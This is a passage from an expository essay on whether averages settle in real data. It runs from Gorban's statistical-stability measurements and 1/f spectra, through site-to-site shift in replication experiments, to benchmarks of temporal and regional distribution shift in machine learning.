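| X-rays from the pulsar PSR J1012+5307 | 13 years | Average stable throughout, standard deviation unstable after several weeks |

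Temperature and rainfall are useful to compare because both were measured in the same places and years. In *Investigation of the Statistical Stability of Air Temperature and Precipitation Fluctuations*, Gorban' (2011) removed the normal seasonal changes in the average and the spread from the Moscow data. He then calculated the parameters both for the whole 43 years and for single years, averaging the yearly curves. He concluded that ordinary probability models are suitable for rainfall over several decades but not for temperature, and he warned that the result might not hold for other regions.

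Gorban' called the rainfall statistically stable in 2011, but his *Experimental Investigation of the Statistical Stability of Meteorological Data* (2017) describes temperature, rainfall and wind speed as all unstable, temperature much more so than rainfall. His *Experimental Studies of the Statistical Stability of Radiation from Astrophysical Objects* (2017) reports that the pulsar's average was stable over the whole 13 years, yet concludes that all three X-ray sources he studied are unstable, the pulsar because of its standard deviation. His general verdict of instability therefore covers series whose averages held steady for the whole period of measurement as well as those whose averages wandered within weeks.

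### Slow settling or none

A series can look much less stable than white noise and still have an average that settles. Warm days tend to follow warm days, so a month of temperatures contains less information than 30 independent measurements. Suppose the correlation between one day's deviation from the seasonal normal and the next day's is 0.8, and earlier days have no further influence. Then γ is about 0.027 after 1,000 days, five times the value for white noise, and about 0.0047 after 10,000 days, six times the value for white noise. The ratio h rises slowly towards 9, while γ goes to zero.

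We would expect such ordinary persistence to cause a departure from white noise after a few weeks. If γ stopped falling as the record grew, that would be evidence of real instability, and h would then rise almost in proportion to the length of the record.

The size of the instability also matters. Gorban' plots h for Moscow's temperatures on a scale that ends at 20. White noise would have a γ of about 0.0005 after 43 years of daily measurements, so γ for the temperatures was at most about 20 times that, or 0.01. This means the running averages typically varied by no more than a tenth of the standard deviation of a single day's temperature. If that standard deviation is 5 °C, a tenth of it is 0.5 °C. A variation of that size could matter a great deal to a climate scientist but very little to someone predicting next winter's heating bills.

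Trends and cycles can also look like instability. Suppose a city's voltage rises 10 volts above its average and falls 10 volts below it each day, and a record starts when the voltage is passing its average on the way up. The running average is 6.4 volts too high after 12 hours and still 1.3 volts too high after 60 hours. After a month the error never exceeds about 0.1 volts. Gorban's voltage record covers only two and a half days, so it cannot show whether his running average would have settled in the same way. The temperature record from Posyet Bay has a similar weakness. He filtered out seasonal changes, but the record covers only eight months, which is too short to establish the bay's normal yearly cycle.

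A trend is harder to deal with. If a city warms steadily by 1 °C over a century, the running average rises by 0.5 °C. The average will eventually settle if the warming then stops for good and will keep rising if the warming continues, but the measurements from that century are the same in both cases.

### The slowest fluctuations

The most general part of Gorban's work connects stability to a process's power spectrum, which describes how much of its variation comes from slow fluctuations and how much from fast ones. In many processes, the power at frequency f is roughly proportional to 1/f^β. White noise has equal power at all frequencies, so its β is 0. With a larger β, slow fluctuations make up more of the variation. Gorban' found that averages settle if β is below 1 but not if β is 1 or more.

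A rough calculation explains the threshold. Averaging over a period T mostly cancels fluctuations that complete many cycles within T, but leaves those that take longer. The variance that remains in the average is therefore roughly proportional to the total power at frequencies below 1/T:

∫ f^(−β) df from 0 to 1/T = T^(−(1−β)) / (1 − β), if β < 1

This shrinks to zero as T grows. If β is 1 or more, the integral is infinite for every T, because the slowest fluctuations have too much power.

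Just below the threshold, averages settle so slowly that the limit has little practical value. The standard error of the average falls in proportion to T^(−(1−β)/2), which gives the following requirements.

| β | Data needed to halve the standard error |
|---|---|
| 0 (white noise) | 4 times as much |
| 0.5 | 16 times as much |
| 0.8 | About 1,000 times as much |
| 0.9 | About 1,000,000 times as much |
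| 1 or more | No amount is enough |

A forecaster with 50 years of data would find little practical difference between β = 0.9, where the average has a limit, and β = 1, where it has none. Processes with β between 0 and 1 have long memory, meaning that the correlation between two measurements falls slowly as the time between them grows. With β = 0.8, for example, the correlation between measurements 1,000 days apart is about a quarter of the correlation between measurements one day apart.

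Spectra with β near or above 1 are common. Flicker noise, or 1/f noise, occurs in metals, semiconductors, liquids, electronic devices and living things. Researchers have studied it for decades without agreeing on a cause, and Gorban' suspects that there are many. He notes that it usually appears in open systems, which exchange matter, energy or information with their surroundings. Summing a series over time can also produce an unstable process, because it raises β by 2. For example, it turns white noise, which is stable, into an unstable random walk with β = 2.

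If a reservoir gained or lost a random amount of water each day and nothing limited its level, the level would follow a random walk and its average would not settle. A real reservoir has a bottom and a rim, so its average level can settle once the level has reached both many times, provided that the patterns of rainfall and demand for water do not change. An engineer who had measured the level only while it was far from the bottom and the rim would see a random walk and might wrongly conclude that the average never settles.

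The same problem affects any measured spectrum. Whether the average settles depends on the spectrum as the frequency f approaches zero, and no finite record reaches that limit. Thirteen years of data contain almost no information about fluctuations that take a century. The spectrum may keep rising at those lower frequencies, or it may level off, in which case the average settles. A process whose correlations fade over about 50 years can look just like a random walk for 13 years, although its average settles over several thousand years.

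### The conjecture that all real processes are unstable

Gorban' conjectured from his measurements that all real physical quantities and processes are statistically unstable, with the possible exception of physical constants such as the speed of light. An official record of the project by the Institute of Mathematical Machines and Systems Problems (2015), *Investigation of Violations of Statistical Stability of Physical Quantities and Processes*, makes the weaker claim that every process has a limited interval of stability. It adds amplifier noise, six months of exchange rates and 11 years of wind speeds near Chornobyl to the list of series. It also concludes that probability is a mathematical abstraction without a physical interpretation, but an average that does not settle is not enough to establish that.

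The weaker version is better supported. In nearly all of Gorban's series he could identify a period over which a model with constant parameters became unreliable, and a forecaster can use that information without deciding what would happen in an endless record. The stronger version needs much more evidence, and Gorban' himself grants that a finite record can show only tendencies towards instability. When he concludes that all real processes are unstable, he is therefore extrapolating both from finite records to endless ones and from about a dozen kinds of series to all other processes.

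His results also depend on his choice of series. Weather, waves, exchange rates and the output of an X-ray source are all affected by conditions that nobody holds constant, so they are likely to show instability and are poor evidence about processes in general. Some quantities outside the laboratory vary no more than coin tosses would, as Lexis found for sex ratios at birth in Prussia, at least over the two years he examined.

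The physicist and mathematician Andrei Khrennikov, by contrast, reports that he could not find experimental data that violate statistical stabilization. The report appears in a footnote to his lectures for physics students, *Introduction to foundations of probability and randomness* (2014). He had reason to look for such data because he had developed a theory of probability for frequencies that do not settle in the usual sense. He suggests that he may have found none because human senses may have formed to recognize only repeatable phenomena, and people design their instruments accordingly. If so, the absence of counterexamples would be weak evidence about nature as a whole.

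His remark is weaker evidence than a systematic search would be, and he does not describe one. Gorban' had been publishing his measurements for several years by then, so the two men may disagree more about how long an average can keep moving before it counts as a violation than about the data.

Few others have examined Gorban's results. In January 2018, Erik Quaeghebeur discussed them on a mailing list for researchers in imprecise probability, which uses ranges of probabilities instead of single values. He wrote that the experiments might be very relevant to the field but that Gorban' seemed to have worked in relative isolation. He had skimmed the books and did not check the measurements.

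### Long memory in electricity grids

Recent data from electricity grids provide an independent comparison, though for the frequency of the alternating current rather than its voltage. In *Understanding the complexity of frequency and phase angle fluctuations in power grids*, Lonardi, Maritz and colleagues (2026) measured the frequency in Britain and South Africa ten times a second from April to October 2025. Both grids aim for 50 hertz, and generators adjust their output when the frequency moves too far from that target. The frequency typically took about 4 minutes to recover in Britain and 9 minutes in South Africa.

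If this were the only process at work, the frequency at one time would be almost unrelated to the frequency an hour or two later. Lonardi and colleagues found that over short intervals the correlations do fall off exponentially, as expected from such a recovery. Over long intervals they fall much more slowly, following a power law, which agrees with earlier findings and is typical of long memory. Their model suggests that this may happen because the frequency fluctuates quickly around a level that depends on the balance between power supply and demand, and this balance changes slowly. It does so partly because electricity markets trade in blocks of 30 minutes in Britain and an hour in South Africa. Lexis had proposed a similar structure for yearly rates, with chance variation around a changing probability.

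These measurements support Gorban's view that correlations in real series can last much longer than simple models allow, but not his conjecture that averages never settle. If correlations continue to fall towards zero and the process is otherwise stationary, the average converges, however slowly. The researchers also split their data by month and found that the overall distribution of frequencies kept its main features. But six months is a short time for a grid, because the rules for generators and the share of wind power can change from year to year.

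## Repeated experiments under the same protocol

Researchers can repeat an experiment under conditions they try to hold constant, which they can't do with the weather or a power grid. In a multi-site replication, several research teams run the same experiment with the same materials and procedure, and each team recruits its own participants. Their results will differ by chance, but if they differ by more than that, something changed that the teams were trying to keep the same. Distribution shift is less likely here than in most other data about people, so finding it would be strong evidence that it is common.

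### Two replication projects

*Beyond reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2025) analyzes 680 studies from two such projects. Each study tests one hypothesis at one site, and together they cover 25 hypotheses and 65 sites.

The first project, Many Labs 1, repeated 13 psychology experiments at 36 sites with 6,344 participants. Twenty-five of the sites were in the United States, and nine ran the experiments online. Schorfheide and You (2025) describe one of the experiments in *Uncertainty in Empirical Economics*. Half the participants read that a program would save 200 people, and the other half read that 400 people would die under it. The researchers then compared how many in each half chose the program. Ten of the 13 effects replicated consistently, so most of the effects are real, but their size may still differ from site to site.

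In the Pipeline project, 25 laboratories tested ten hypotheses about moral judgment. The project leader invited laboratories with access to people among whom the original findings should, in theory, replicate. Many Labs 1 accepted volunteer laboratories without this condition, so we would expect smaller differences between sites in the Pipeline project.

### How prediction intervals test an assumption

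The true effect at a site is unknown, so nobody can check directly whether a 95% confidence interval contains it. Jin and colleagues instead used the data from one site to predict the estimate at another. For each assumption about distribution shift, they calculated an interval that should contain the second site's estimate 95% of the time if the assumption is true. They then measured the interval's coverage, which is the share of all site pairs in which it contained that estimate.

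Suppose each site has 176 participants, the average in Many Labs 1, and half of them receive the treatment. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, each site's estimate has a standard error of about 0.15, and the difference between two sites' estimates has a standard error of 0.21. Without any shift, a 95% prediction interval for the second site's estimate extends 0.42 to either side of the first site's estimate. If the true effects also vary between sites with a standard deviation of 0.15, the same interval covers the second estimate only 84% of the time. With ten times as many participants at each site, coverage falls to 45%, because the interval gets narrower while the true effects vary as much as before. Lexis's yearly rates also showed the most excess variation where he had the most observations.

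In both projects, intervals that assumed no shift covered fewer than 95% of the estimates. Schorfheide and You ran a similar test on Many Labs 1 with 80% intervals. They sorted 396 estimates into groups of similar sites running the same experiment and predicted one estimate in each group from two or five others.

| Estimates included | Sites used for each prediction | Coverage if a group shares one true effect | Coverage if true effects vary within a group |
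|---|---|---|---|
| All 396 | 2 | 64% | 80% |
| All 396 | 5 | 71% | 88% |
| 288, without three effects that replicated weakly or not at all | 2 | 54% | 76% |
| The same 288 | 5 | 63% | 81% |

Leaving out the weakest effects lowered coverage, probably because an effect that is close to zero everywhere cannot vary much between sites. Coverage also depends on how the sites are grouped. When Schorfheide and You regrouped them, coverage rose from 64% to 73%, which is still too low for an 80% interval.

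They also found lower coverage outside psychology. For trials of behavioral "nudges" by two US government units, 80% intervals covered only 38% or 42% of the estimates, depending on the grouping. But the trials in a group often used different nudges or targeted different behaviors, so this is weaker evidence about repetitions of one experiment. For microcredit trials, coverage was 73%, but with only 15 groups, the shortfall from 80% could easily be chance.

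Low coverage can mean that the true effects differ or that the standard errors are too small, and Schorfheide and You note that their method can only test the two together. The standard errors may be too small if, for example, participants in the same session influence each other, much like Bortkiewicz's travelers who share an accident. But if a session includes both treated and untreated participants, anything that affects them equally cancels out of the estimated effect. Real differences between sites therefore more plausibly explain most of the shortfall.

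### Adjusting for who takes part

The sites recruited different people, which could explain why their results differ. Under covariate shift, a treatment has the same effect everywhere on people with the same recorded characteristics, and sites differ only in their mix of people. Both projects recorded characteristics such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology, so Jin and colleagues could test this explanation.

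They used two standard adjustments. Entropy balancing reweights the first site's participants so that their average characteristics match those at the second site. A doubly robust estimator combines such weights with a model of how the outcome depends on the characteristics, and it works if either the weights or the model is correct.

Neither adjustment brought coverage up to 95%. Coverage was sometimes lower than without an adjustment, because these methods underestimate the remaining uncertainty. The adjusted estimates also weren't reliably closer to the second site's result. Jin and colleagues cite a similar finding from welfare-to-work experiments, where differences in recorded characteristics explained less than 10% of the discrepancies between sites.

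Some of the shift must therefore be conditional shift, at least relative to the characteristics that the researchers recorded.

### Measuring the two kinds of shift

Earlier researchers had concluded from results like these that conditional shift is larger than covariate shift. Jin and colleagues found that conditional shift is often smaller when both are measured in standard deviations.

They start with a quantity φ, calculated for each participant, whose average is the treatment effect. If half the participants receive the treatment, φ is twice the outcome for a treated participant and minus twice the outcome for an untreated one. Let P be the distribution at the first site and Q the distribution at the second, and let φ_P(X) be the average of φ at the first site among people with characteristics X. The difference between the two effects is then

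θ_Q − θ_P = {E_Q[φ_P(X)] − E_P[φ_P(X)]} + E_Q[φ − φ_P(X)]

The term in braces is due to covariate shift, and the last term is due to conditional shift. Both depend on how much φ varies as well as on how far the distribution has moved. Suppose both parts of the distribution move by 0.1 standard deviations. If the recorded characteristics predict little, φ_P(X) might have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the remainder, φ − φ_P(X), a standard deviation of 2. Covariate shift then changes the effect by 0.02 and conditional shift by 0.2, although the two shifts are equally strong.

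To remove this difference in scale, Jin and colleagues use two standardized measures:

conditional shift = E_Q[φ − φ_P(X)] / sd_P(φ − φ_P(X))

covariate shift = √( (1/L) · Σ (E_Q[X_ℓ] − E_P[X_ℓ])² / Var_P(X_ℓ) )

The sum runs over L uncorrelated characteristics. The second measure uses the characteristics themselves because the standard deviation of φ_P(X) can be close to zero, and dividing by it would give very unstable results.

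For most pairs of sites, the measure of covariate shift was larger than the conditional shift. Pairs with more covariate shift also tended to have more conditional shift. For instance, an American site and a foreign site usually differed more in both respects than two American sites did.

Conditional shift can still cause most of the difference between two sites' results, as it does in the example. But its strength is usually unknown until someone measures outcomes at the second site, while covariate shift can be estimated from a survey of participants. Jin and colleagues therefore adjust the estimate for the recorded characteristics and then widen the interval on the assumption that conditional shift is no stronger than covariate shift.

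| Assumption about the second site | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|
| Same distribution as the first site | Too low |
| Covariate shift only | Too low, sometimes lower than with no adjustment |
| Worst possible shift up to a set size | Reached 95%, with much wider intervals |
| Conditional shift no stronger than covariate shift | Reached 95% in most cases, with much narrower intervals than the worst-case method |

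The worst-case method had an unrealistic advantage because Jin and colleagues set the allowed amount of shift using data from all the sites. Their own method improved when they used results for other hypotheses from the same sites to estimate the usual ratio of conditional to covariate shift. Coverage was then close to 95%, and the intervals were nearly as narrow as those computed with the true ratio.

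### The random shift model

The random shift model offers an explanation for why the two kinds of shift go together. It describes how one site's distribution could arise from a common distribution:

1. Divide the possible observations into m parts, each with probability 1/m.
2. Draw a positive random weight W for each part, independently and with an average of 1. Multiply each part's probability by its weight, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
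3. Draw n independent observations from the resulting distribution.

Suppose an analyst wants to know the average μ of a variable under the common distribution, where its standard deviation is σ. Let μⱼ be the variable's average within part j. After the reweighting, the overall average is off by

Σ Wⱼ(μⱼ − μ) / Σ Wⱼ ≈ (1/m) · Σ (Wⱼ − 1)(μⱼ − μ)

because the weights add up to about m and the deviations μⱼ − μ add up to zero. The terms in the sum are independent, so their variances, Var(W)(μⱼ − μ)², add up. If the parts are so small that the variable hardly varies within them, the average of (μⱼ − μ)² is about σ². The reweighting therefore moves the average with a variance of Var(W)·σ²/m. Drawing only n observations adds the usual σ²/n, which gives the formula in Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift*:

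variance of the measured average ≈ σ² · (1/n + Var(W)/m)

With weights of variance one, this is σ²(1/n + 1/m). The first term is the sampling uncertainty, which comes from observing only some of the possible cases. The second is the distributional uncertainty, which comes from drawing those cases from a slightly different distribution. More observations from the same site reduce only the first term. The table shows the case m = 1,000 and σ = 1.

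| Observations | Standard error if i.i.d. | Standard error with random shift | Actual coverage of a 95% i.i.d. interval | Equivalent number of i.i.d. observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.105 | 94% | 91 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.045 | 83% | 500 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.033 | 45% | 909 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 5% | 999 |

With 100 observations, the analyst can ignore the shift. With a million, the i.i.d. formula gives a standard error of 0.001, but the true one is about 0.032, so the resulting confidence interval almost always misses μ.

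The result depends on m only through the ratio Var(W)/m, so doubling both m and Var(W) changes nothing, and m does not count anything in the world. Analysts have to estimate this ratio from data. *Calibrated inference* (2022) proposes a way to do so with a single dataset. The analyst estimates the same quantity in several reasonable ways, for instance by adjusting for different sets of variables. If the estimates disagree by more than sampling error would explain, the analyst widens the interval accordingly. This requires good reason to think that all the methods would agree if there were no shift.

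Collecting data at more sites reduces both kinds of uncertainty. If the shifts at different sites are independent, ten sites with 1,000 observations each give a standard error of 0.014, compared with 0.033 for one site with 10,000. *Predicting data value before collection* (2025) develops a method for choosing data sources when shifts are random. It notes that classic methods such as stratified sampling account for covariate shift but not for changes in P(Y|X).

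### Random and worst-case shift

In the random shift model, every variable's average tends to move by the same number of standard deviations. If average age and income differ a lot between two sites, unrecorded characteristics that influence the outcome probably differ about as much. Conditional shift in an experiment should be weaker still, because researchers assign the treatment at random with the same probability at every site, so the part of the variation in φ that comes from treatment assignment does not shift.

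The model does not guarantee 95% coverage, though. With many recorded characteristics, it implies that the ratio of conditional to covariate shift is roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of at most 1. If the standard deviation were exactly 1, conditional shift would be stronger than covariate shift for about a third of pairs. For 95% coverage, the standard deviation must be about 0.5 or less. The success of the simple bound is therefore mainly an empirical finding about these experiments. For a chosen confidence level, Jin and colleagues suggest using a multiple of the normal quantile. At 95%, for example, 0.75 times 1.96 would allow conditional shift to be up to 1.47 times as strong as covariate shift.

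Worst-case methods make no assumption about the direction of the shift, only about its size. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann (2022), in *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference*, give an example for the average of a normally distributed variable with a standard deviation of 1. The 95% interval is

measured average ± (1.96/√n + √(2δ))

where δ is the largest allowed Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. As in the random shift model, part of the uncertainty remains however large n becomes, but here it is much larger. Suppose the random weights follow an exponential distribution, which can have a mean and variance of 1. The divergence is then about 0.42, and √(2δ) is 0.92. With m = 1,000, a random shift of this size typically moves the average by only 0.032. To move it by 0.92, an adversary would have to raise the probability of high values and lower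 that of low values throughout the distribution. Random changes go in both directions and mostly cancel out, which helps explain why the worst-case intervals were so wide in the replication projects.

### Where the model applies

Both projects consist of psychology experiments, and Jin and colleagues limit their conclusions to similar settings, where researchers try to keep everything the same and the remaining differences are unintended. The model would not fit if one site deliberately recruited students and another only middle-aged people. The bound would also fail if every site filled the same quotas for age, gender and income, because the measured covariate shift would be zero but participants could still differ between sites in ways that nobody recorded.

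Jin and colleagues also analyzed four hypotheses in 13 groups of participants, which the original researchers had chosen expecting them to differ. The bound still held for most pairs of groups, but the intervals were wider than necessary because conditional shift was much weaker relative to covariate shift. A likely reason is that the researchers had varied the recorded characteristics more than the unrecorded ones.

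The model could fit well even if the real shifts arose differently. Jin and colleagues themselves show that a similar pattern can arise in the simpler models used in meta-analysis, where each site has its own randomly drawn parameters, if recorded and unrecorded characteristics vary about equally between sites.

The model also treats the participants at each site as i.i.d. draws from that site's own distribution, a hypothetical "superpopulation". Because this is an assumption, the replication projects don't show whether each site has a single distribution, though they are good evidence that the sites don't all share one.

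### Checking for random shift in other data

To check whether a shift looks random, Zhang and Rothenhäusler take many uncorrelated combinations of the recorded variables, calculate how much the average of each differs between two places, and divide the difference by its sampling error. Without a shift, the results should follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A sparse shift might produce a few very large values among ordinary ones. A random shift still produces a normal distribution, but with a larger standard deviation. For example, with 10,000 observations in each place and Var(W)/m = 0.001, the standard deviation would be about 2.4.

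They found the pattern of a random shift in five years of daily sales of 50 items at ten stores. But sales on one day are related to sales on the next, so the true sampling error is probably larger than their formula gives. That extra error could produce the same pattern even if the stores did not differ.

Zhang and Rothenhäusler also apply the shift model to sales prediction. They train a predictor of sales at one store, then adjust it with summaries of another store's data, such as the average demand for each item. The size of the adjustment depends on the estimated strength of the shift. In the sales data, this reduced prediction errors more than an adjustment that assumed i.i.d. data.

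Jeong and Rothenhäusler extend the model to datasets that shift in related ways. They studied gene activity in 44 types of human tissue from 450 donors and compared how strongly 1,000 random pairs of genes vary together in different tissues. For some tissues, the values in one predicted those in another well, with an R² of 0.71 in one example. For others, the values were almost unrelated, with an R² of 0.02. The extended model can describe both cases by letting the random weights of different tissues be correlated. But tissues differ because they have different functions in the body, not because of many small accidents, so here the model describes the differences but doesn't explain them.

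Many real shifts probably have both a systematic and a random part. For example, a new clinic may have older patients than the old one and also differ from it in many small ways. To model both parts, *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) multiplies each probability by a fixed factor that depends on recorded characteristics and by a random factor. The model reduces to covariate shift if all the random factors equal 1, and to the random shift model if there is no fixed factor.

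The random weights can also change over time, as in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025). The long-run average can still settle, as it can when yearly rates vary independently around a fixed level.

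## Tests on data split by time or place

To look for drift in existing data, researchers train a model on some years, hospitals or regions and test it on others. They then compare the result with the model's performance on unseen cases from the training years or places. If all the data came from one distribution, the two results would differ only by chance.

### Why a random split hides drift

Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, describe data from several periods as a mixture. Each period t has its own distribution Pₜ, and

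training distribution = Σ λₜPₜ and test distribution = Σ μₜPₜ

where the weights λₜ and μₜ are the shares of cases from each period. As with the shuffled product reviews, a random split gives the training and test sets nearly the same weights, so the two distributions match however much the periods differ. A split by time gives the later periods no weight in training and the earlier ones no weight in the test.

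Suppose a lender has ten years of data, and a warning sign predicts default correctly for 90% of borrowers in the first five years but only 60% in the last five. If the lender splits the data at random, a model that relies on the sign has an error of 25% on both the training and the test cases, so nothing seems wrong. If the lender instead trains the model on the early years and tests it on the late ones, the error rises from 10% to 40%, which is the result the lender needs if it plans to use the model next year.

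Adversarial validation would not help after a random split, because the split itself made the training and test cases alike.

### The rebuilt ImageNet test set

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for two standard benchmarks and tried to change nothing else. The benchmarks were CIFAR-10, which has small images of ten kinds of object, and ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 categories. The new ImageNet photographs came from the same website, Flickr, and a similar period, and paid workers checked them using the original instructions. The models' accuracy still fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the best model went from 83% to 72%.

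To look for the cause, Recht and colleagues split the change in a model's error into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

Here L_S and L_S′ are the errors on the old and new test sets, and L_D and L_D′ are the true errors under the distributions behind them. The last part is due to chance, and with 10,000 new images, chance could explain a difference of only about one point. The first part arises if researchers have tuned their models to the old test set over the years. In that case, recent models, which had the most tuning, should have lost much of their lead on the new images. Their lead grew instead, which leaves the middle part, a difference between the two distributions, as the explanation.

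That difference came from how people had selected the images. Recht and colleagues could recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate photographs. Some detail of the selection had changed despite careful documentation, even though the kinds of objects photographed had not. Differences in accuracy on later data may also come partly from selection, since the way people sample and label cases can change along with the cases themselves.

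### Wild-Time

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, mostly between sources of data or in the mix of groups. They cover applications such as medical images, satellite photographs and code completion. In *Wild-Time*, Yao and colleagues did the same for shifts over time, with five datasets and six tasks. For each task, they trained one model on the earlier periods and another on all periods, then tested both on the same cases from later periods.

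| Task | Earlier cases, trained on earlier periods | Later cases, trained on earlier periods | Later cases, trained on all periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex of students in yearbook portraits | 98.0 | 79.5 | 94.6 |
| Land use in satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 57.8 |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 73.0 | 61.3 | 57.2 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 91.0 |
| Topic of a news headline | 79.4 | 70.4 | 78.1 |
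| Subject of a scientific paper, from its title | 53.8 | 45.9 | 52.1 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for deaths in hospital. There, the figure is the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.

Performance falls by 11.5 points on average from the first column to the second. The paper's abstract gives an average drop of 20%. That is hard to reconcile with these results, since even the relative drop averages only about 15%.

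The last column is the most informative, because a drop between the first two could mean that the later cases are harder. In five of the six tasks, a model trained on all periods did nearly as well on the later cases as the first model did on the earlier ones, so most of the drop in those tasks comes from training on old data. This assumes that the combined training data contained none of the later test cases, since any overlap would make the last column too high. The exception is readmission, where training on all periods gave a worse result, although the difference is only slightly larger than the usual variation between training runs.

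The drop on the hospital tasks may also reflect a change in record-keeping. The inputs are codes for diagnoses and treatments, and American hospitals switched to a new coding system in October 2015, during the test period.

Wild-Time cannot show how common drift is, because Yao and colleagues accepted only datasets in which performance dropped substantially and gradually. They left out a dataset on how strongly drugs bind to proteins because its shift was too sudden. In that dataset, the correlation between predicted and measured binding was 0.72 for a model trained on all years and 0.36 for one trained only on the earlier years.

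### Tabular data

In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) ran similar tests on tabular data, where each case is a row of recorded values such as age and income. They used 15 tasks with yes-or-no outcomes and split the cases by place or group instead of time. The models in the table below are well-tuned sets of decision trees, a strong standard method for such data.

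| Outcome | Training and test cases differ in | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Student answers the next question correctly | School | 34.5 |
| Borrower repays a home equity loan | Estimated risk | 22.6 |
| Person has public health insurance | Disability | 14.5 |
| Diabetic patient returns to hospital within 30 days | Source of admission | 5.9 |
| Person has diabetes | Race | 4.5 |
| Person votes in a presidential election | Region | 2.6 |
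| Household receives food stamps | Region | 2.4 |
| Person earns at least $56,000 | Region | 1.3 |

The median drop over all 15 tasks is 5.1 points. Gardner and colleagues chose these tasks for having a significant drop, so they don't show a typical amount of shift. Even so, the three shifts between regions are small. The drop for voting is only 1.6 times its standard error, so chance could explain it.

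Much of the variation between tasks correlates with changes in how common the outcome is. Suppose 10% of the training cases are positive and a model always predicts "negative". Its accuracy is 90% on the training data but 60% in a place where 40% of cases are positive. Gardner and colleagues found that accuracy before the shift and the change in the frequency of outcomes together explain 99% of the variance in accuracy after it. Methods designed for label shift still did not close the gap in accuracy, possibly because P(X|Y) changed as well.

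Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, examined which kind of shift causes such drops. They tested 86,000 model configurations on natural shifts in five tabular datasets and found that conditional shift, a change in P(Y|X), was the most common. They argue that earlier benchmarks implicitly focused on covariate shift, so findings about which algorithms do well may not hold under conditional shift.

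This result fits the replication projects, where conditional shift could cause most of the difference between two results even when it was no stronger than covariate shift, measured in standard deviations. The result also depends on which inputs the data include, as with the hospital's scanners. For example, a difference in the cost of living between two states can look like conditional shift if the census table leaves it out.

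*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) explains that the distinction helps developers choose how to respond to a shift. They can reweight the data they have, record a missing variable or collect new cases from the target population. These options differ greatly in cost, and reweighting is useful mainly when the mix of inputs has changed.

### When the split changes the ranking

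Developers also use test results to choose between methods, so drift matters even more if it changes which method scores best. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) first checked 100 tabular datasets from existing benchmarks. At least 53 may drift because people collected the data over time, but only 15 of these have the dates needed for a split by time.

They then assembled eight datasets with dates, mostly from industry, for tasks such as predicting loan defaults and delivery times. For each dataset they made three splits by time and three random splits of the same sizes, and tested four methods 15 times on each. In six of the eight datasets, XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, had a smaller lead over neural networks on the splits by time than on the random splits.

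Rubachev and colleagues suggest that XGBoost may exploit information about time that leaks between the training and test sets in a random split. Suppose snow delays every grocery delivery on one evening. A random split puts some of these deliveries in the training set and others in the test set, so a model can learn that orders from that evening arrive late. This information wouldn't help predict next month's deliveries. Methods that look up similar past cases may gain even more from such leaks. TabR, one of these methods, beat a simple neural network on two datasets with random splits but did slightly worse on both in the main results, which use splits by time.

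The differences between methods are often small. For Russian house prices, XGBoost has an average error of 0.2419, and a neural network with specially encoded numerical inputs has 0.2438. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.0043 for that network's results on the same data, more than twice the difference between the two methods. A developer who trained each method once could easily get the opposite ranking.

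### Temporal drift matrices

Holzinger and Colletti replace the single split with a table of results, which they call a temporal drift matrix. They divide the data into periods. For each period i, they train a model on data up to and including i, then test it on every period j, using only cases it has not trained on. The entry Mᵢⱼ is the performance of the model with training cutoff i on data from period j. For example, one entry in the matrix for yearbook portraits is the accuracy of a model trained on portraits up to 1950 and tested on portraits from 1960.

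Three averages summarize the matrix:

- The in-period score is the average of Mᵢᵢ, the performance on new cases from the last training period.
- The future score is the average of all Mᵢⱼ with j later than i.
- The decay is the in-period score minus the future score. For error measures the order is reversed, so a positive decay always means worse performance on later data.

Holzinger and Colletti used 37,921 American yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013, 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, and titles and abstracts of papers posted on arXiv, an online archive, from 2000 to 2025. The models had to predict a student's sex, a reviewer's star rating and a paper's subjects. The table gives each family's average decay, with its future score in parentheses.

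| Model family | Portraits: accuracy, % | Reviews: squared error (lower is better) | Papers: AUC, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple feed-forward networks | 10.7 (69.3) | 0.080 (0.841) | 3.0 (94.5) |
| Convolutional networks | 13.3 (77.4) | 0.095 (0.872) | 3.1 (94.8) |
| Residual networks | 13.1 (75.6) | Not tested | Not tested |
| Recurrent networks | Not tested | 0.117 (0.813) | 3.0 (95.0) |
| Transformers | 9.2 (63.7) | 0.092 (0.802) | 2.9 (95.0) |
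| Frozen pretrained encoders | 9.1 (62.6) | 0.075 (0.996) | 4.1 (91.4) |

Convolutional networks process an image by combining information from small local areas, and residual networks are a deeper version of them. Recurrent networks process text one word at a time, while transformers relate all parts of the text to each other. With a frozen pretrained encoder, the researchers train only a small final layer on top of a network already trained on a large outside dataset.

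Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the models which fit a period best learn details specific to it, such as hairstyles, and lose the most accuracy when those details change. On the portraits, though, the weaker models lost less accuracy partly because they started closer to the 50% that guessing gives. The convolutional networks fell from 90.7% to 77.4%, losing about a third of their advantage over guessing. The frozen encoders fell from 71.8% to 62.6%, losing about 42% of theirs.

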